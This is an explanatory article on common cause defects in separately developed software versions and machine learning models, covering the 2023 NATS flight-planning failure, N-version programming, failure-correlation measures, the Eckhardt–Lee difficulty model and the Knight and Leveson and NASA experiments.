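# Common cause defects in separately developed software and machine learning models

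## Several versions of one system and the claim that they fail independently

A common cause defect is a flaw that several versions of a system get from something they share, such as a specification, a software component or a training dataset, and that makes them fail together. In reliability engineering, the usual protection against failure is redundancy, which means including more parts than the job needs so that one can take over from another. Redundancy works well against parts that wear out. Software does not wear out, so since the 1970s engineers have tried a variant in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and makers of machine learning systems now do much the same with trained models. The more often these versions fail on the same input, the less the extra ones help. People who argue that such a system is safe or secure often assume that its versions fail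 together only by coincidence.

### Why a second copy does not help against a design defect

Two identical disk drives in separate rooms rarely fail in the same hour, which leaves time to replace the failed one. Copying a program, however, also copies its design faults, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*. A design fault is present from the first day but does no harm until a particular input triggers it, and copies that receive that input all fail at once.

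That happened to UK air traffic control on 28 August 2023. NATS (En Route) Plc, the country's main provider of air traffic services, ran a system that took in airlines' flight plans, worked out which part of each route lay in UK airspace and passed the details to controllers. The system had a primary and a backup. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel for the Civil Aviation Authority, traces the failure to a single valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

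The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because a European system had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. The software accepted it because the original plan contained a DVL, but that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight now appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived. The primary system treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its design required. The backup took over, ran the same search on the same plan and disconnected itself too, about 20 seconds after the plan had first arrived.

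Staff then had to enter plans by hand, at roughly 60 an hour instead of a typical busy rate of 800. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the CAA panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The two systems had separate equipment rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which are sensible precautions against a fire or a power cut. Both NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware and interface failures. But both machines ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so the backup gave effectively no protection against a software defect.

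A backup running the system's original 2018 software would probably have kept working. In June 2024 NATS tested that software on the same flight plan and found that it would have set the plan aside for manual handling and carried on with the rest. Both the 2018 software and the supplier's 2021 rewrite lacked code that NATS had asked for in its design document to handle duplicate waypoint names. The 2018 version happened to have another check that caught the consequence, and the rewrite lost that check.

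Identical copies sometimes survive a software defect because many software failures depend on what else the computer is doing at the time, and two machines that are not in lockstep are rarely in exactly the same state. Littlewood and colleagues cite field records showing that Tandem computers, which ran two loosely coupled copies of the same software, tolerated 82% of software-caused failures. Running identical copies doesn't help when the input alone triggers the defect, as the Paris flight plan did.

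### Multiversion programming and voting

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed multiversion programming, also known as N-version programming, in 1977 and 1978. In this method, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions on every input, and a small component called the voter compares their outputs.

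With three versions, the voter normally outputs any answer that at least two versions give. If one version is wrong, the other two outvote it. If two give the same wrong answer, the voter outputs that answer. If two are wrong in different ways, there is no majority, and the system has to stop or use a fallback. Systems with an obvious safe state, such as a reactor that can shut down, can use only two versions and shut down whenever they disagree. The pair is then dangerous only when both versions give the same wrong answer.

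Using several versions appealed partly because it might save money. Avizienis suggested in 1984 that combining versions that had not been fully verified might both raise reliability and lower cost. The early trials were too small to settle that. Chen's trial used seven programs and 32 test inputs, and groups of three still failed about 10% of the time. Industry adopted the idea anyway. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) lists railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among the applications.

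The closest machine learning equivalent of this arrangement is the ensemble, a group of models trained for one task whose outputs a rule combines. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes three image classifiers of different design that each identify a road sign. The basic rule is a majority vote, but the paper also tests rules that give more weight to confident or reliable models. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends varying the model design, the training data or the random starting point, because identical copies could all fail in the same way. It also describes ensembles as combining models "that make independent errors", a much stronger claim than that the models differ.

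Mobileye's *True Redundancy* design for self-driving cars uses two perception channels. One development car drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The production car combines the two channels.

The newest form is one model checking another's work. In April 2026 GitHub, the code-hosting company, introduced a feature called Rubber Duck, in which a model from a different AI family acts as an "independent reviewer" of its coding agent. By May, according to GitHub (2026), Anthropic's Claude could review sessions led by OpenAI's GPT models and vice versa. Microsoft has a research tool in which GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it. A reviewer differs slightly from a second version because it sees the first model's answer before giving its own. The main question is still how likely it is to miss the mistakes the first model makes, which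 Littlewood and colleagues asked about error-checking code in 2001.

Better voting rules cannot correct shared errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give an example with two detectors given a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. No voting rule will find the dog, so the system will get one or two of the three objects right, depending on how it combines the detectors' outputs.

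### Diversity is not independence

A *version* is one of several programs or trained models that do the same job, and a *channel* is a version together with the hardware and sensors it runs on. A *defect* (older papers say "fault") is a flaw in a program or model that makes it fail on some inputs. A *failure* is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match.

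The words "or missing" and "whether or not" were once disputed. One of Avizienis's former students argued that a multiversion system fails only when its versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that if producing nothing counts as success, any program can be made as reliable as you like by having it abort every time.

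A *common cause* is something the versions share that makes them fail together. *Diversity* means differences in how people build the versions or what they build them from. *Independence* is the statistical property that one version's failure on an input does not change the probability that another fails on it.

A program that fails on an input will usually fail on it every time, so the randomness is in which input comes next. A version's failure probability is the probability that the next input falls in the set of inputs on which that version fails. For two versions, the probability of coincident failure is the probability that the next input falls in the overlap of their sets. Independence is therefore a claim about how likely the next input is to fall in that overlap, which depends on how people use the system as well as on the code.

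For example, three programmers might each write a program that turns a date into a day of the week. Program A always assigns February 28 days, so it rejects 29 February as invalid. Program B accepts 29 February but, because of a formula error, returns the weekday of 1 March. Program C cannot handle a 366th day and returns nothing for 31 December in a leap year. The programs share no code and have different defects. If the dates are drawn evenly from a four-year cycle of 1,461 days, each program fails on one date in 1,461.

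If A and B failed independently, they would both fail on about one date in 2.1 million (1,461 × 1,461). They actually both fail on one date in 1,461, because they fail on the same dates. A and C never fail together, which is better than independence. Both pairs are diverse, but neither is independent. Knowing that the code differs, or even that the defects differ, is not enough to determine which kind of pair you have.

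The everyday meaning of "independent" can mislead, because teams can work independently, and a reviewer can be independent of an author, without their products failing independently. Littlewood and colleagues complain about the "profligate" use of the word in this field and note that only its statistical sense has a formal definition.

### The argument for multiplying

The case for treating separately built versions as independent has four steps:

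1. The versions were developed separately.
2. Separately developed versions contain different defects.
3. Versions with different defects fail together no more often than chance.
4. So the probability of joint failure is the product of the separate probabilities.

People rarely state the claim of independence this explicitly. Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" was only that independent programming efforts would give a low probability of similar errors in two or more versions. Knight and Leveson objected that nobody had said how low, so no experiment could test the conjecture. Assuming statistical independence gives a definite prediction, and some practitioners were already doing so. Bishop likewise distinguishes the modest assumption that separate development produces different defects, and so makes coincident failures less likely, from the "much stronger" assumption that lets you multiply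 the versions' failure probabilities.

The modest assumption is enough to justify building a second version, but the number in step 4 requires the strong one. Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct if the versions are independent, meaning that they fail together exactly as often as chance predicts. If they fail together less often than that, the product overestimates the risk of joint failure. The problem is in the earlier steps. Step 1 describes how people worked, step 2 what is in the code, and step 3 how the code behaves in use, and each inference from one step to the next needs its own evidence. A shared specification can put the same defect into programs written by people who never met, which would make step 2 false. Programs A and B above satisfy step 2 but not step 3. Knight and Leveson tested independence on 27 separately written programs and rejected it.

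The argument is still in use. On an undated page about its safety method, Mobileye writes that splitting perception by sensor type increases "independence" (its quotation marks), in the sense that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the subsystems' probabilities of missing it. Cameras and lidar work on different physical principles, which is a better reason to expect different failures than having two teams write the same program, but it doesn't establish how much the failures overlap. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend diverse channels for self-driving vehicles but advise against assuming that they fail independently.

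Whether two versions fail independently makes a large difference to how often they fail together. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. If they are independent, they fail together once in a million demands. But if the second channel fails on one in ten of the demands that defeat the first, the joint rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate under independence. If it fails on all of them, as the backup did in August 2023, the second channel adds nothing. For conventional software, Bloomfield and colleagues read the experiments as showing that a second version improves reliability by one or two orders of magnitude on average. That is a worthwhile improvement, but smaller than the three orders of magnitude that independence would give in this example.

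The independence assumption also greatly reduces testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure. For once in a million, the number is about 4.6 million. An engineer who assumes that two channels fail independently can multiply their failure rates, and so needs only 4,600 demands for each channel. Mobileye lists this among the benefits of its design, because it can validate each subsystem separately against a much lower target. But if both channels handle the same 4,600 demands without a failure, the test by itself supports only a joint failure rate below one in 1,000. The other factor of 1,000 comes from the assumption that they fail independently.

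## How failure correlation is measured and why input difficulty creates it

The usual measure of how far two versions' failures overlap is the failure correlation, written φ (the Greek letter phi).

### The failure correlation φ

To find φ, testers run both versions on the same inputs, write 1 for each failure and 0 for each success, and calculate the ordinary correlation between the two lists. If version A fails with probability pA and version B with probability pB, then

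P(both fail) = pA·pB + φ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities, and the second corrects for correlation. The formula is the definition of correlation rearranged, so it holds for any two versions, however they were built.

Suppose pA and pB are both 0.001, as in the earlier example of two channels. The product pA·pB is then one in a million, but the square root is about one in 1,000, so even a small φ matters. With φ = 0.1, the versions fail together on about one in 10,000 inputs, roughly as they did when the second channel failed on one in ten of the demands that the first failed on. With φ = 0.01, they fail together on about one in 91,000, and even φ = 0.001 doubles the independent rate. Ruling out correlations this small takes a lot of testing. In 10,000 inputs, versions with φ = 0.1 fail together about once on average, and more than a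 third of the time they don't fail together at all.

Two versions with failure rates pA and pB cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, or less often than pA + pB − 1. The lower limit only matters if the two rates add up to more than 1. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors would coincide 0.5% of the time, but the true figure could be as high as 5%.

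These limits also restrict φ, so a value close to zero can be misleading. If A fails on one input in 1,000 and B on one in ten, φ cannot exceed about 0.095. At that value B fails every time A does, so it is useless as a backup for A. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of the highest value that the error rates allow. The negative range is even narrower. Programs A and C in the earlier date example never fail together, which is the best possible result for a pair, but their φ is only −0.0007.

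A lower φ doesn't necessarily mean fewer joint failures, because the separate failure rates matter too. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether language models could judge if claims were true, using either the models' text outputs or probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell from 13.3% with text to 9.1% with probes. This was because the probes were more accurate, as the errors were no less correlated (0.28 with probes, 0.25 with text).

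Bishop measures failure correlation with a dependency factor, D, the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the reliability gain from voting divided by the gain expected under independence. Hardware engineers often use the beta factor, the probability that, when one channel fails, the others fail too from the same cause.

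The same pair of versions can look very good or very bad depending on the measure. The pair above has failure rates of 0.001 and φ = 0.1. In a system that works as long as either version does, its redundancy effectiveness is 90%, because the second version works in nine out of ten cases where the first fails. Its D is about 100, because the two still fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The 90% is more useful for deciding whether to build a second version, but the factor of 100 matters when checking a claim of one failure in a million.

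### The Eckhardt–Lee model

The formula for φ doesn't explain why versions written by separate teams should have correlated failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation that holds even if the teams are completely isolated from each other.

Eckhardt and Lee treated writing a program as a random draw. A specification and a set of working methods make some programs more likely than others, but they do not determine which one a team will write. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on input x. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a team can produce only four programs, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. The first three programs fail on a certain input and the fourth does not, so the difficulty of that input is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7.

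Two isolated teams correspond to two independent draws. The main result then takes four steps:

1. A randomly drawn version fails on input x with probability θ(x). Averaging this over all inputs, weighted by how often each comes up in use, gives the overall failure probability: p = E[θ].
2. For a fixed input x, the two draws are independent, so both versions fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
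3. Averaging over inputs again, the probability that both versions fail on the next input is E[θ²].
4. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. So E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The p² term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent, and Var(θ) is the added probability of joint failure. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only when θ is the same for every input that can occur. So, on average, versions from the same process fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

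For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each causing a tenth of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, this probability would be one in a million. The correlation φ is about 0.1.

What matters is how unevenly the difficulty is spread. In each row of this table a single version fails on one input in 1,000:

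| Share of inputs that are hard | Difficulty of those inputs | Both versions fail | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.099 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

In the second row, no input causes more than one program in 100 to fail, but joint failures are still ten times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee warn that failures are independent only if difficulty is constant across inputs, not merely low. They thought constant difficulty unlikely in most applications. Difficulty is not constant if most inputs cause no failures and a few cause some.

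The error from assuming that versions fail independently grows as versions are added. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. Majority voting among five versions made failure about 100 times rarer than with a single version, but it would have been more than 100,000 times rarer if the versions had failed independently. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

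Adding versions can even make a system less reliable. On an input that causes 60% of programs to fail, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program, and each extra pair of versions increases the chance of a wrong majority. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is more reliable on average than a single version if no input causes more than half of all programs to fail. If versions failed independently, an average failure rate below one half would be enough.

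The probability that three versions all fail is E[θ³], which p and φ do not determine. Suppose that, instead of the 1% of hard inputs above, one input in 20,000 makes every program fail and another 1.8% have a difficulty of about 0.053. Single versions and pairs then fail exactly as often as before, but three versions fail together about five times as often. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could capture coincident failures. The same caution applies to summaries such as the effective number of votes, which expresses a panel of correlated judges as a smaller number of independent ones.

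### Independent on each input but dependent overall

The versions are independent only once the input is known, which is why step 2 of the derivation can assume independence and step 4 ends without it.

In the worked example, version B has a one in ten chance of failing on an input known to be hard, whether or not version A has failed on it. In normal use, nobody knows whether the next input will be hard, so B's chance of failing is one in 1,000. If A fails on that input, the input must be hard, so B's chance rises to one in ten, even though nothing has passed between the versions or the teams.

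Eckhardt and Lee make the same point with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

Failures of physical equipment can be correlated for a similar reason. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps of the same type, only one of which needs to work. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, some environments stop every such pump and the others stop none, so the second pump adds no protection. R. P. Hughes published a model of this kind for hardware in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's model.

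A φ measured on a test set applies to that mix of inputs, and a test set made up of equally difficult problems can hide the correlation that matters in use. If testers used only the hard inputs from the worked example, they would find that each version fails 10% of the time and both fail 1% of the time, exactly as independence predicts, and would report a φ of zero. On the full range of inputs, φ is about 0.1 and there are a hundred times as many joint failures as independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same holds for operating conditions, since two versions that fail independently in every mode of operation can still fail dependently overall if the modes differ in how often they cause failures.

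### Why different defects can cause coincident failures

The difficulty function counts how many programs fail on an input, regardless of the cause. Ten programs with unrelated defects raise θ(x) as much as ten programs with the same defect, if they all fail on x. Eckhardt and Lee deliberately counted both kinds of coincident failure, including cases where the versions give different wrong outputs. They had in mind critical systems such as flight control, and they assumed that nothing else could step in safely if the versions failed to agree.

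Sometimes an input is hard in the everyday sense. Littlewood's example is landing an aircraft in severe wind shear, which is harder to program for than level flight in good weather. Different programmers might well make different mistakes in handling the landing. For machine learning models, the development process includes the training data, so a gap in a shared dataset can make the same inputs hard for every model trained on it.

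But an input can also have high difficulty without being hard for any programmer. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system. Bishop describes a follow-up in which researchers used modified programs, whose defects they could switch on and off individually, to measure how often each pair of defects caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than chance would predict. Most of these came from known problems in the specification, but some clusters involved defects that had little or nothing in common.

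The researchers eventually traced these clusters to error masking. Suppose a program should raise an alarm if any one of several conditions is true. If it wrongly decides that one condition is true, its output is still correct as long as another condition really is true. The mistake only shows when all the other conditions are false. The input determines which conditions are true, so the same inputs expose the mistakes in both versions.

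Suppose the correct output is "no alarm" on 1% of inputs, and internal mistakes are masked on all the others. If each version independently makes an internal mistake on 10% of inputs, each visibly fails on one input in 1,000, and both fail on one in 10,000. According to Bishop, the dependency factor in such cases is roughly one divided by the probability that the correct output is "no alarm", here 100. This factor doesn't depend on how often the internal mistakes occur. Bishop argues that some masking occurs in all programs, since any step that reduces many values to fewer can hide an error.

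Bishop gives another case from a NASA experiment on software for an aircraft's inertial measurement unit. One module had to detect faulty sensors so that later calculations could ignore them. Two versions had different defects in this module, but both versions tended to fail when a sensor's status changed, so their failures coincided in bursts. Comparing the defects in the code would have revealed this only if someone also asked when each would take effect.

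### Two different development processes

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both versions come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions from different processes, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each process has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. On a fixed input x, both versions fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

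P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which θA and θB are the same, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so joint failures can be rarer than they would be if failures were independent.

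It takes a lot of separation to get there, however. Suppose two groups of inputs, X and Y, each make up 1% of the total, and neither process ever produces a program that fails on the other 98%. In every row below, each version fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would give one joint failure per million inputs:

| Process A's difficulty on X and Y | Process B's difficulty on X and Y | Joint failures per million inputs |
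|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.09 | 18 |
| 0.0998 and 0.0002 | 0.0002 and 0.0998 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 and 0 | 0 and 0.1 | 0 |

In the second row the two processes have opposite strengths, each nine times better on one group than on the other. They still fail together 18 times as often as independence predicts, because they share the 98% of inputs that are easy for both. To fail together less often than independence predicts in this example, each process has to be about 200 times better on one group than on the other. In the last row the versions never fail together, even though each has defects.

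According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found negative covariance in a rather contrived case, using data from a study in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and Miller found positive covariance in Knight and Leveson's data. The reactor software project also had pairs of defects that never coincided. Bishop explains that two similar functions each produced a 0 or a 1, and that one always gave 1 when it was wrong while the other always gave 0. The correct answer could not be both 0 and 1, so the two functions could not be wrong at the same time.

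If engineers could show that the covariance between the two difficulty functions was negative, multiplying the two failure rates would give a cautious estimate instead of an optimistic one. At the time, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify that assumption for a real system. Estimating the two functions takes many programs from each process, and a real project has one or two.

The model still supports using two different processes, A and B, because a mixed AB pair fails, on average, no more often than the worse of the single-process pairs, AA and BB. But if B produces much less reliable programs than A, an AB pair may fail more often than an AA pair, even if quite different inputs are hard for each process. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the benefit of mixing does not always extend to majority voting. They report that even when three processes are equally reliable on average,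 a trio with one program from each can be worse than a trio built from just one of the processes.

### Assumptions and objections

Both models describe averages over all the programs that a process could produce, while a safety argument concerns the two or three programs in a particular system. A particular pair can fail together more often than the average for its process, or never, even if that average is high. For two finished programs, the first formula in this section applies directly. The difficulty functions give the joint failure rate to expect before anyone has measured it.

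The population of programs is also mostly hypothetical. Estimating θ(x) for even one input requires many programs written separately to the same specification, and programming contests are among the few sources of them. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) applied both models to 36,123 contest programs written to one specification. Nobody will know Var(θ) for a new reactor or aircraft system, so the models undermine the independence assumption without providing a number to use instead.

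Another assumption is that inputs arrive independently, with probabilities that do not change over time. This is reasonable for a reactor protection system that has to act once every few months, but not for a flight control system that reads its sensors many times a second, because each reading depends heavily on the one before. Littlewood and colleagues suggest treating a whole flight, or some other long period of operation, as a single input. The models then apply, but each test takes much longer.

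Step 2 of the derivation assumes that the two programs are independent draws. Salako and Strigini (2013) object in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures* that this is unlikely in practice. Developers often have similar training and use the same reference books, and every correction to the specification reaches all the teams. If these shared influences make both teams' programs more likely to fail on the same inputs, joint failures will be even more common than Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts.

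But Salako and Strigini also point out that completely isolating the teams may not be best. Correcting an error in the specification may spread one team's view of the problem to the others, but it also removes a likely cause of defects in every version, so some communication could be better than none. They show that a manager might even improve reliability by deliberately creating negative dependence between the teams' work, perhaps by choosing the second team's methods after seeing where the first team struggled. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separate software versions for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

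Finally, the models describe versions at a single moment, while real programs change as people test and fix them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the theory to debugging and examines a possible trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but the versions less diverse. For instance, if both teams use the same tests, they will tend to remove defects that affect the tested inputs, so the remaining failures will be concentrated on the inputs the tests missed.

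It is hard to predict which effect will be larger. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) examined how the benefit of a majority vote among three versions changed as the versions became more reliable. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on average 19 times as often as a trio. When Littlewood and his colleagues removed the 15 least reliable of the 27 programs to imitate a better development process, the ratio fell to 7 before rising to 92.

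A NASA experiment with 20 programs showed the opposite trend. Under one set of simulated sensor failures, single programs failed on 0.64% of inputs, 64 times as often as trios. Under another, they failed on only 0.004% of inputs, about twice as often as trios. The 2000 paper acknowledges that neither experiment was designed to study this question, and changing the sensor conditions is not the same as improving the programs. Still, the opposite trends are a good reason not to assume that a correlation measured between two early versions will hold after both teams have fixed their bugs.

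## Shared mistakes in programs written by separate people

Step 2 of the argument for multiplying is that separately developed versions contain different defects. Early projects cast doubt on this. Bishop describes a German experiment with three reactor shutdown programs, each written in a different language. Ten defects each appeared in two of the three programs. Most of the defects that got past acceptance testing came from the specification.

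Two other early projects counted an output as correct whenever both programs agreed on it, so they could not have noticed a shared defect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson give this as one reason for running their own experiment, which was the first whose main aim was to test whether versions fail independently.

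### The launch interceptor experiment

The programmers were 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system, a problem that came from an aerospace company. Each program reads simulated radar reflections and checks them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

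Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. Students could use any reference books, as programmers at separate companies would. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Every program got a different set, because a single set would have removed the same defects from all of them.

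The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, meant to represent the system's use over its lifetime. The reference answers came from a 28th program, which an earlier project had run on several million cases. A program failed if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed on just under 1% of inputs and produced more than half of all the failures.

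More than one program failed on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 125. Two programs failed together on 551 inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on the other 119. Three or more programs therefore failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected if failures were independent.

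Knight and Leveson formally tested whether the programs failed independently by calculating how many standard deviations separated the number of joint failures from the number that independence predicts. The result was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

### What the programmers got wrong

Several students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles when the specification required programs to compare the angles themselves. Comparing cosines works in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Knight and Leveson had given everyone a comparison function that treated nearly equal numbers as equal so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures. The cosine hardly changes for small angles. An angle of 0.1° is twice as large as one of 0.05°, but their cosines differ by only about one part in a million. A program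 that compared cosines could therefore treat two different angles as the same. The shared function did not cause this error in programs that compared the angles themselves.

Some programmers also made a mistake with three points on a straight line. The angle at one of these points is 0° if the point is at an end and 180° if it is in the middle, but these programmers remembered only the 0° case.

Knight and Leveson did not attribute the joint failures to the specification. They had rewritten it to remove ambiguities that a team at the Research Triangle Institute had run into when using the same problem earlier. The two mistakes above are also errors in geometry and arithmetic, which a programmer could make even after reading the specification correctly.

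A shared teacher or classroom could not explain the correlated failures. In their later reply to critics, Knight and Leveson note that all of these failures involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart. A program by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had defects that caused failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

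The remaining explanation is the problem itself. The students' questionnaire answers about which parts had given them the most trouble were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function describes this uneven difficulty.

Shared mistakes only partly explained the correlated failures. According to Bishop, no single defect appeared in more than four of the 27 programs, yet as many as eight failed at once. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to the code and found that apparently different errors, some in unrelated parts of the programs, also caused correlated failures. Certain unusual inputs were hard to handle correctly in several parts of the calculation, so programs with errors in different places still failed on the same inputs. The experiment therefore counts against step 3 of the argument as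 well as step 2.

The launch interceptor problem may have been an unusually bad case. Bishop points out that its specification combines many conditions with a logical OR, which creates many opportunities for the error masking described earlier. He estimates that masking alone could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as common as independence predicts. The observed rate was about ten times the prediction.

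### The dispute over development discipline

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the result. Their main complaint was that Knight and Leveson had tested what Avizienis called a "casual programming process" instead of multiversion programming. They said the process had no required development method and that its acceptance test was far too small. Avizienis thought a disciplined process would have removed most of the defects before acceptance.

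Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the published definition of the method, which was to write several versions independently. The students had done their own testing, and the 200 cases were only a check that each program was fit for the experiment. They also noted that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although they conceded that Kelly's inputs may have been deliberately hard.

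The critics' best evidence came from a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six two-person teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. The teams worked full time for 12 weeks under strict rules about communication. Before acceptance they removed 82 defects, including only one identical pair. Testing after acceptance found five more, including one identical pair.

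These figures count defects, so they don't show whether the programs failed independently. The Los Angeles team published no failure rates and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, never tested for independence. Knight and Leveson also doubted that the six programs were very diverse. Their own experiment used a six-page specification that left out all information about algorithms, while the Los Angeles specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. The Los Angeles programs also had to compare intermediate results, and a program that failed could restart with values taken from the others, so they all needed the same internal variables.

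Diversity and good voting are hard to achieve together. The more often the versions must agree on intermediate results, the less freedom their programmers have to solve the problem differently.

Still, disciplined development does seem to help. Bishop describes a follow-up by Lyu and a colleague that used a refined version of the Los Angeles process. After two rounds of acceptance testing, 11 of its 12 programs had no known defects, and testers found no remaining defects that came from the specification. Before the second round, three programs voting together failed on average about 13 times less often than a single program, or 58 times less often if the voter could also correct a program's errors. Without that correction, the gain from voting was no better than the factor of 19 in Knight and Leveson's experiment, even though the refined process had produced better programs.

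Knight and Leveson asked for a controlled comparison of different development methods on the same application, and said that nobody had done one. They also doubted that more testing would remove the defects that matter most. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the defects that cause correlated failures. A tester may well overlook the same cases that several programmers overlook.

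Avizienis objected to the word "experiment" because it implied that others could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson replied that they had published both the procedure and the specification. In 2026 researchers repeated the procedure with AI coding agents in place of the students.

### The NASA experiment

A larger experiment with a more careful process had meanwhile reached the same conclusion. In 1985 NASA's Langley Research Center had 20 two-person teams of graduate students at four universities write software for an aircraft navigation instrument. In all, 60 programmers developed and certified the programs, which were run on more than 900,000 further inputs after acceptance and certification tests. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports that the programs' failures were not independent.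 Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, was a member of the research team.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, looked for the misconceptions behind the failures. The instrument has eight accelerometers, two on each of four triangular faces, and the software must identify the faulty ones. It does this partly by comparing the faces in pairs, which gives six comparisons. If one face is faulty, the three comparisons that involve it should fail.

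Occasionally four comparisons failed. Five programs from three universities could not handle this, generally because their programmers had assumed it would never happen. The programs failed in different ways. One declared the whole instrument faulty, while another gave a wrong answer in only three of the 15 possible combinations. But this oversight made a program from Illinois and one from Virginia fail on exactly the same inputs.

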